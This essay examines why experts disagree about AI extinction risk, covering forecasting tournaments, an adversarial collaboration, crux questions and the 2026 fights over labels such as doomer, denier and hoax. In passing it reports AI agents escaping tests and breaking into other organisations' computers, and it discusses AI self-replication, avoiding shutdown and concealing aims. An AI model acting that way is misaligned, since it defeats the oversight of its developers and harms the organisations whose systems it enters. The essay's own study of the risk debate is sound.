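AI experts changed their views very little when they compared reasons. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

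Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating their estimates as evidence came in. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that they were already right, on questions where no result could embarrass them for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between near and distant forecasts also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should expect little danger in the next few years, but that reasoning doesn't as easily explain why they misjudged everyone else.

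Critics thought the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that two months was too little time to discuss those arguments alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that after so much time on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI was hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

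### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

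The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. They also questioned specialists from DeepMind, the British government and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's view and tried to find questions that mattered to both of them. Moderators stepped in a few times when the online discussion turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

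The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without talking to the skeptics.

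When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides, the two groups' lists matched well, so the groups had not misunderstood each other in any obvious way. A concerned participant with the alias Yael summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" (many separate things would have to go wrong) and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" (many separate things would have to go right). Most participants also seem to have got along. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still thought the others had missed their point.

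It would be easy to conclude that the skeptics were stubborn, but there is some arithmetic in their favour. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she says 0.1% now, and thinks there is a probability *q* that she will later say 1% or more, then

*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *q* ≤ 10%

She should therefore expect her view to stay roughly the same at least nine times out of ten. A skeptic whose view barely changes after two months of good arguments may be closed-minded, or she may have heard nothing that surprised her.

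### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened. From these estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer would be expected to change one person's view, and how much closer it would bring two people's views.

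The best question for bringing people together was whether METR or a similar research group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair shows how it works. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If METR found these abilities, Blake would barely move but Yael would rise to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake thought a positive finding 15% likely and Yael thought it 31.5% likely, which the researchers combined into 22%:

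expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The most useful question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would be expected to close the gap by about one percentage point, mainly because Yael would become less worried if nothing happened. A positive finding would have raised the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

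Several favourite topics of public argument were useless as cruxes. Faster American economic growth, a partisan split over AI and compulsory testing of AI systems would not have changed the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned gave it 10%. But the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would have been 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried if it did. AI has since solved some very famous problems, whether or not they meet the exact terms of that question. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, these results should hardly have affected their view of the danger, even though they made some claims about AI's incompetence untenable.

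Each group's best question was about people like themselves. The skeptics would have become much more worried if superforecasters did. The concerned group cared about five named researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere conformity. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds, something has probably happened. Still, if labels do harm among experts, they are likely to do it here, because calling someone a *doomer* or a *denialist* signals to listeners that they should ignore that person's change of mind.

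The institute has tried other ways to find such questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had AI experts arrange possible events in branching diagrams, with a probability at each branch. This method may find better cruxes, but two people who disagree strongly can't expect any single question to bring them together. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that people who knew of such a question would already disagree less.

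### Skeptics who were worried

The organisers' names for the two camps were much politer than *denialist* and *doomer*, but some participants still objected to them. Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because Blake was also concerned about the risk, and was grouped with the skeptics only for giving a far lower probability of extinction by 2100. Gus, another skeptic, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". One skeptic thought the policy response should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, because both were much too high.

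When the organisers asked about longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes, the two groups gave similar answers. The median skeptic put the chance that AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. The groups disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

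They also disagreed about whether AI systems would tend to develop goals that made killing people useful, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to early warnings. These disagreements reflected a deeper one about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group's starting point was the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

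The usual labels don't fit these views. Someone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100 is hardly an AI denialist. The median concerned participant, who might be called a doomer, thought there was an 80% chance of getting to 2100 without an existential catastrophe.

### How their forecasts have fared

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration run until 2030, but some of the tournament questions can already be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had predicted for 2035 and the experts for 2030.

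The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This should lower confidence in how well the skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters, judge the speed of AI progress. But over all 38 questions the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been too optimistic about other technologies. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

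The institute also found that all the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates of risk were close to zero. A person can be right about the Olympiad and wrong about extinction, or the reverse, so four surprises about what AI can do don't settle how it will affect people. But if AI keeps advancing faster than the skeptics expected, their argument that 2100 is too soon for disaster will get weaker, because much of their low estimate depended on timing.

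### How much to blame on labels

These exercises are fairly good evidence that labels are not the main cause of the disagreement. Participants in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on each other's arguments, mostly without rudeness, and ended with about the same views they started with. They disagreed because of differences such as their views on theoretical arguments and on how quickly the world changes, which would exist even if nobody had coined *doomer*.

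The evidence is weaker because no exercise included a comparison group that did the same work while the other side called them names. Civil discussion may therefore leave estimates unchanged while insults push them further apart, as rude comments did in one experiment on the public. The participants may also have heard the labels for years beforehand, and eight weeks of polite discussion might not undo the effect. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly but worked well with others. Such people are probably harder to provoke than the average expert on social media, and possibly harder to persuade.

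*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars were describing themselves and their colleagues, so the figures probably overstate their open-mindedness. They could also run a study together and look at the result. People who disagree about AI risk by 2100 have no comparable result to look at, so it isn't surprising that their views moved less.

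### Is there a consensus to deny?

Neither earlier nor newer surveys have found a consensus on the size of the risk, so no one can be said to deny one. In the newest comparison, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a standard survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among AI researchers. The models learned from much the same writing, so their agreement shouldn't be treated as a consensus of 241 independent opinions.

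*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Because the survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, someone who accepts all these estimates need not be a doomer and could even think extinction absurd.

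Estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers the question that the AI models later got, which has no time limit, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Estimates also depend a great deal on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly different version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. These people had chosen to attend, so they were not a random sample, and their mean estimate before anyone had spoken was 50.5%.

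Expert opinion about timing is no more settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023, and that different wordings of the same question produce very different answers. In 2025, a quarter of one expert panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026, so the lower quarter were badly wrong, but making a bad forecast doesn't make someone a denialist.

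Some of the spread in experts' estimates may come from giving a single number when they don't know enough to settle on one. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have stars. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and reporting both figures is more honest than picking one. An expert who says 5% and another who says 20% may each have a range in mind that includes the other's figure.

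Field offers a different explanation for the disagreement. In his survey, the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises his results as a rough division into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Some of the less worried experts surely haven't done the reading, but their lack of worry may explain why, since people who find the idea of AI catastrophe silly have little reason to study it. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration did do the reading, and their views barely changed.

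### Describing positions without labels

Other writers have tried to describe the disagreement better instead of measuring it. The best-known attempt concerns the 2023 dispute over the open letter calling for a six-month pause, in which researchers who study bias and surveillance accused the letter's supporters of ignoring present harms. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024, first posted in 2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that even the bland names for the two camps, "short-term" and "long-term", are loaded. "Short-term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, even though discrimination will be around for a long time, and "long-term" flatters the people it describes. Using "safety" to mean only preventing extinction also excludes harms such as an arrest caused by a faulty algorithm.

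Bristow and colleagues found that each camp had insulted the other. People worried about present harms had called the other camp's fears pseudo-religious, and people worried about extinction had dismissed present harms as "pet issues". Behind the insults, the researchers identify a factual disagreement about whether AI systems that nobody can control are at all likely, which contributes to many of the others. The camps also differ in values, over whether to put first helping the greatest number, including future generations, or helping those who are worst off now. Both nevertheless want many of the same regulations and think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough.

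Even so, the essay needs names for the camps. It uses "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized to mark them as stereotypes, and includes an instruction for hurried readers to skip the description of the stereotypes and go straight to the debunking.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrite critics' objections from interviews and opinion pieces as numbered premises, which separates the arguments from the people who made them. One objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing today. In their version, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future and draws politicians towards laws about future AI. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

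Anyone who disagrees can now say which premise they reject. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many people with nothing to sell. These replies are reasonable, and they support what experiments on the public later found about distraction. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a critic might want to check whether the paper states the premises as strongly as a critic would. A critic who finds them weak can propose better ones, which isn't possible with a label like *denialist*.

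In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues tried to turn a polarised argument into a list of things to build. They propose institutions that let humans live alongside AI without losing meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to set those institutions up. This might get people who disagree about P(doom) working on the same problem, but the proposal doesn't include a test of this.

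### What two opposing camps agreed on

Two widely read forecasts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon surpass humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, on the *AI 2027* side, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. They also had to clear up common confusions about the phrase "normal technology", which shows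 that people can misunderstand even a mild label.

That July, several of the people involved met at a two-day workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise they couldn't find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied. It appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By "strong AGI" it means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The two sides agreed on eleven points:

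1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade.
3. AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then.
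5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Today's AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems on its own.
8. AI companies should be more open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
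10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

A reader who knew these people only as doomers and denialists would expect almost none of this, least of all the sixth point. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust AI systems to behave, and the *AI 2027* team wants businesses to use them.

A large disagreement remains. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The team thinks progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the need to learn from the real world will hold it back. Evidence can bear on this disagreement, and the two sides said they were working together on ways to measure which future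 was approaching. The discussion doesn't seem to have won anyone over to the other side, but it did let them stop arguing about the things they agreed on.

However, agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast right. Under the fourth point, both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after that forecast, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. People had chosen the problem, and mathematics isn't quite what most people mean by science, but the forecast already looks much too cautious.

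## Doomer, denier and hoax after the resignation of September 2026

From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Until then, arguments about losing control of AI had mostly been about forecasts. Now they were also about events, and anyone who said the break-ins never happened was denying an established finding. But the break-ins didn't establish how likely AI is to kill everybody, and people using these labels that autumn often confused that question with whether the break-ins had happened.

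### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done AI research for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

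Coxon's best-known sentence was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, since colleagues hear the same arguments and may share the same mistakes. Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later.

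Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked AI companies to keep training models, but more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that the summer's worst break-in suggested to him that a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common standards among companies in democracies, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

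Amodei mentioned in passing that people had long accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He also said that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His account suggests that he changed his mind because of new evidence, not years of name-calling. It may be unreliable, since he is about to sell shares to the public, but it is consistent with his actions in 2023, when he signed the statement on extinction but not the letter asking for a pause.

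### "AI risk deniers"

On 14 September The Nation published David Futrelle's essay "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". Futrelle had expected progressive critics of AI to amplify the summer's warnings, but he wrote that a "surprisingly large subset" of them dismissed the reports as marketing.

*Denier* implies an established risk to deny. The risk that AI agents can break into computers without permission is established, but the risk of extinction isn't. A critic who dismissed the reports of break-ins without reading them therefore deserved some criticism. Futrelle's essay distinguishes these risks better than its headline does. He points out that even people who doubted that rogue agents were about to take over the world could see that a criminal might direct such agents at a water treatment plant.

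Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin two days later is a good test of whether the label fits. He thinks AI is already doing real damage and that talk of extinction distracts from it. He also argues against the extinction story on the grounds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers talk about its "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, but the story of an AI takeover depends on those goals being real causes, which can produce further goals such as avoiding being switched off.

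Seymour's argument has a gap, since a badly set thermostat can still freeze the pipes. The agents broke into other people's computers regardless of what, if anything, was going on inside them. But the further claim that a system would conceal its aims for months and then act on them is less well supported, and he is entitled to question it. Answering him requires evidence about how AI systems behave over long periods. Calling him a denier wouldn't supply any, and it would mislead readers into thinking he considers AI harmless.

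### "Sales pitch"

Seymour's own label for the warnings was *criti-hype*, which presupposes that the claims behind them are inflated. Unlike many who call the warnings marketing, he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He complains that the companies use the danger to justify building the technology.

The cruder form of the marketing charge doesn't fit Coxon well. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and employees' shares vest (become theirs to keep) only after six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had shares in OpenAI, so he could profit a little if fear makes the whole industry look more valuable. But accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in front of 100 million readers and encouraging senators to ban its main project would be a risky way to raise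 the value of those shares. Futrelle says that nobody clearly explained how such a parting attack could be marketing for the company Coxon was leaving.

In Fortune in October, Serazio argued that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that Coxon's and Amodei's warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He noted that technologists issued similar warnings in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

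If the charge is about the effects of warnings rather than anyone's intentions, Coxon's lost shares don't refute it. People could test it by checking whether warnings raise investment. The investment after 2023 is poor evidence that they do, because AI also became far more useful in those years. In the short run, warnings may have had the opposite effect. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) carried an Agence France-Presse report that the growing alarm in mid-September had sent stocks falling. A few bad days on the stock market don't refute Serazio, who is writing about years, but they suggest that investors don't simply treat warnings that AI might kill us as good news.

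### "Hoax"

President Trump responded on the same Monday as Futrelle, rejecting the warnings in six posts on his own social network. He wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax". He described the idea of an AI takeover as even wilder than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam", and called opponents of AI and data centres traitors.

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so calling the fear of AI a hoax implies both that AI will not take over and destroy the world and that the people spreading the fear know it is false. The first claim is a forecast that may well be correct, but the second is almost certainly wrong about many of them. Hubinger gained nothing obvious by announcing that his employer had no plan, and the fear is older than both his employer and OpenAI. Judged on both claims, *hoax* is the least accurate of the three labels, even if Trump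 is right about the danger.

The word *another* in that sentence also presupposes earlier hoaxes, and his list of them includes global warming. Someone who replies that the danger from AI is real disputes the claim about AI but leaves the one about the climate unchallenged.

A few months earlier, Bregman had compared people who doubt AI's power to climate deniers, and Trump now compared people who fear it to climate scientists. The comparisons contradict each other, and neither is evidence about AI.

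Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He meant the question to raise suspicion, but an obvious answer is that some of those leaders are frightened. Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, a dispute that had mostly divided experts was dividing the leaders of the two parties.

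### Who was writing "doomer cult"?

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and a host of the podcast *All-In*, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and the threat that freely available AI models posed to the big companies.

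In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) made the same accusation against the accusers. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. In one, the accounts called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk, a "doomer cult". In others, they linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the research group METR, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine predated September and spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

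Many of the busiest accounts were connected to the AI industry, to political groups it funds or to the White House. They included those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the pro-industry political group Leading the Future. But Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

Johnston is a participant in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies over safety, and his article sides with the people under attack. He searched for attacks on one side, and there is no matching count of *denier* or *shill*, so his figures can't show whether that side uses labels more than its opponents do. Searching by keyword finds only posts that contain the chosen words, and AI tools can misclassify a joke or a quotation. One would also expect the spike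 with or without coordination, since a post with over 100 million views can anger many people on the same day. To show a coordinated campaign, he would need evidence such as shared drafts or payments for posts. He does have decent evidence that the burst of labelling came after the event.

### The argument about money

Johnston concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public, and that they deserve the same skepticism as any powerful interest. Critics can add that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Newspaper readers would often want to know who funds a safety group quoted in a story, just as readers of the Lancet letter would have wanted to know about Peter Daszak.

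The companies' interests are easier to see. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its head proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. In his newsletter, Karpf adds that Amodei was "very concerned about all this" and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The criticism is fair, because going ahead with the IPO is hard to reconcile with a literal belief that the company is in an emergency, though less so if Amodei thinks the most careful company needs the money to stay ahead.

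Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei because of his interests, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants the government to leave AI companies mostly alone. Karpf wants it to regulate them with real penalties, because voluntary monitoring by outsiders achieves little without penalties. So even if the suspicion is entirely justified, it doesn't settle how much the government should regulate AI companies.

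Donors don't divide neatly into sides either. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was one of the first big donors to Leading the Future. But in November he and Altman published a memo in which they asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

### From "panic" to "regulatory capture"

On 29 September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. The tone in Washington then got worse. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Sacks had already used the word *panic* in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The word presupposes that the fear is bigger than the danger, much as *the hype about AI* presupposes exaggeration.

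Reporters also used "panic" in their own voices. Basu wrote that Trump had declared war on "the AI safety panic", and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, wrote that AI leaders were turning a complicated debate into "an impossible moral panic". Neither article argues that the danger is small, but readers may accept that assumption more readily from a reporter than from Sacks.

Curi also describes a distrust unrelated to panic. Officials complained that Amodei had attended the White House meeting without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic told the government about the incidents on 8 October and made them public on a Friday evening. It says it briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who favours regulation, said that people can't trust billionaires to keep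 them safe, a view compatible with thinking the danger is enormous.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason for anyone who states a P(doom) to say what they assume about both. Amodei asked Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next.

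Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent the rules to its own advantage. His argument, quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, is about fixed costs. Suppose that complying with the rules costs every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter, so it would hardly notice. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose half of it:

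burden = fixed cost / revenue = 10 / 20 = 50%

That is a better argument than *hoax* or *psyop* because it identifies something people can look up and change. If the law applies only to the few companies with the most powerful models, the start-up pays nothing. But VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Deciding which models to exempt therefore involves a trade-off. A rule can also favour big companies and still prevent a disaster, and Sacks's argument leaves open whether there is a disaster to prevent.

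Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with what Trump said in September, if both meant the same rules. Trump was suspicious of the companies' appeals because he thought regulation would ruin them, while Sacks was suspicious because he thought it would cost them little and hurt their rivals.

VandeHei and Allen also chose a loaded word, "stop", for their headline, in which AI leaders beg "Stop us, please!" But Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting, and the November plan would let development continue. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws. After the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, claimed that members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed" regulation, which would have to survive a presidential veto. Hardly anyone has ever used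 "heavy-handed" for a law they were campaigning for, and Londono calls the preferred alternative "light-touch".

### Did opinion move?

Americans were worried about AI well before Coxon resigned. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, and in mid-2025 YouGov found that 43% were concerned it might end the human race. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The last figure isn't good evidence of a surge, because the three pollsters asked different questions. Comparing their results directly would also imply that concern fell by 18 points between 2023 and 2025, while AI was getting much more capable.

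Comparing results from a single pollster is safer. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI became more prominent to the public in one week of September than in the whole previous year. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is consistent with this. So attention to AI jumped, and worry probably grew too.

The first break-ins, the year before, apparently attracted less attention than one person quitting over the danger and the heads of several AI companies then agreeing that they should slow down. The resignation and the agreement were events, although they consisted largely of words. The big burst of *doomer cult* and *hoax* came afterwards, so the labels may have helped to keep the subject in the news but are unlikely to have started the rise in attention.

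It is harder to say whether *hoax* then pushed Republicans the other way. The experiments on party cues suggest it should have had some effect, since the word came from their own leader. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after his posts, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, compared with 80% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 77% approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of how he was handling AI, and 42% weren't sure. If the posts had an immediate effect, it wasn't large enough to make most Republicans prefer innovation.

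A few days later, between 18 and 21 September, YouGov found a much wider gap on another question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". Perhaps the word *hoax* had begun to influence Republicans. Or the gap may have been there all along, because a person can want safety to come first without thinking that the risks are very serious. To test these explanations, a pollster would have needed to ask Republicans the same question in the first week of September and again in the third, preferably using the same people. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of *hoax* from that of everything else that happened in those two weeks.

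Later polls don't suggest that the label reduced worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that worries crossed party lines.

Most people had not become doomers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about what it could do for science. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity by itself. Those who had spent the autumn calling each other doomers and deniers were mostly arguing about the threat from AI itself.
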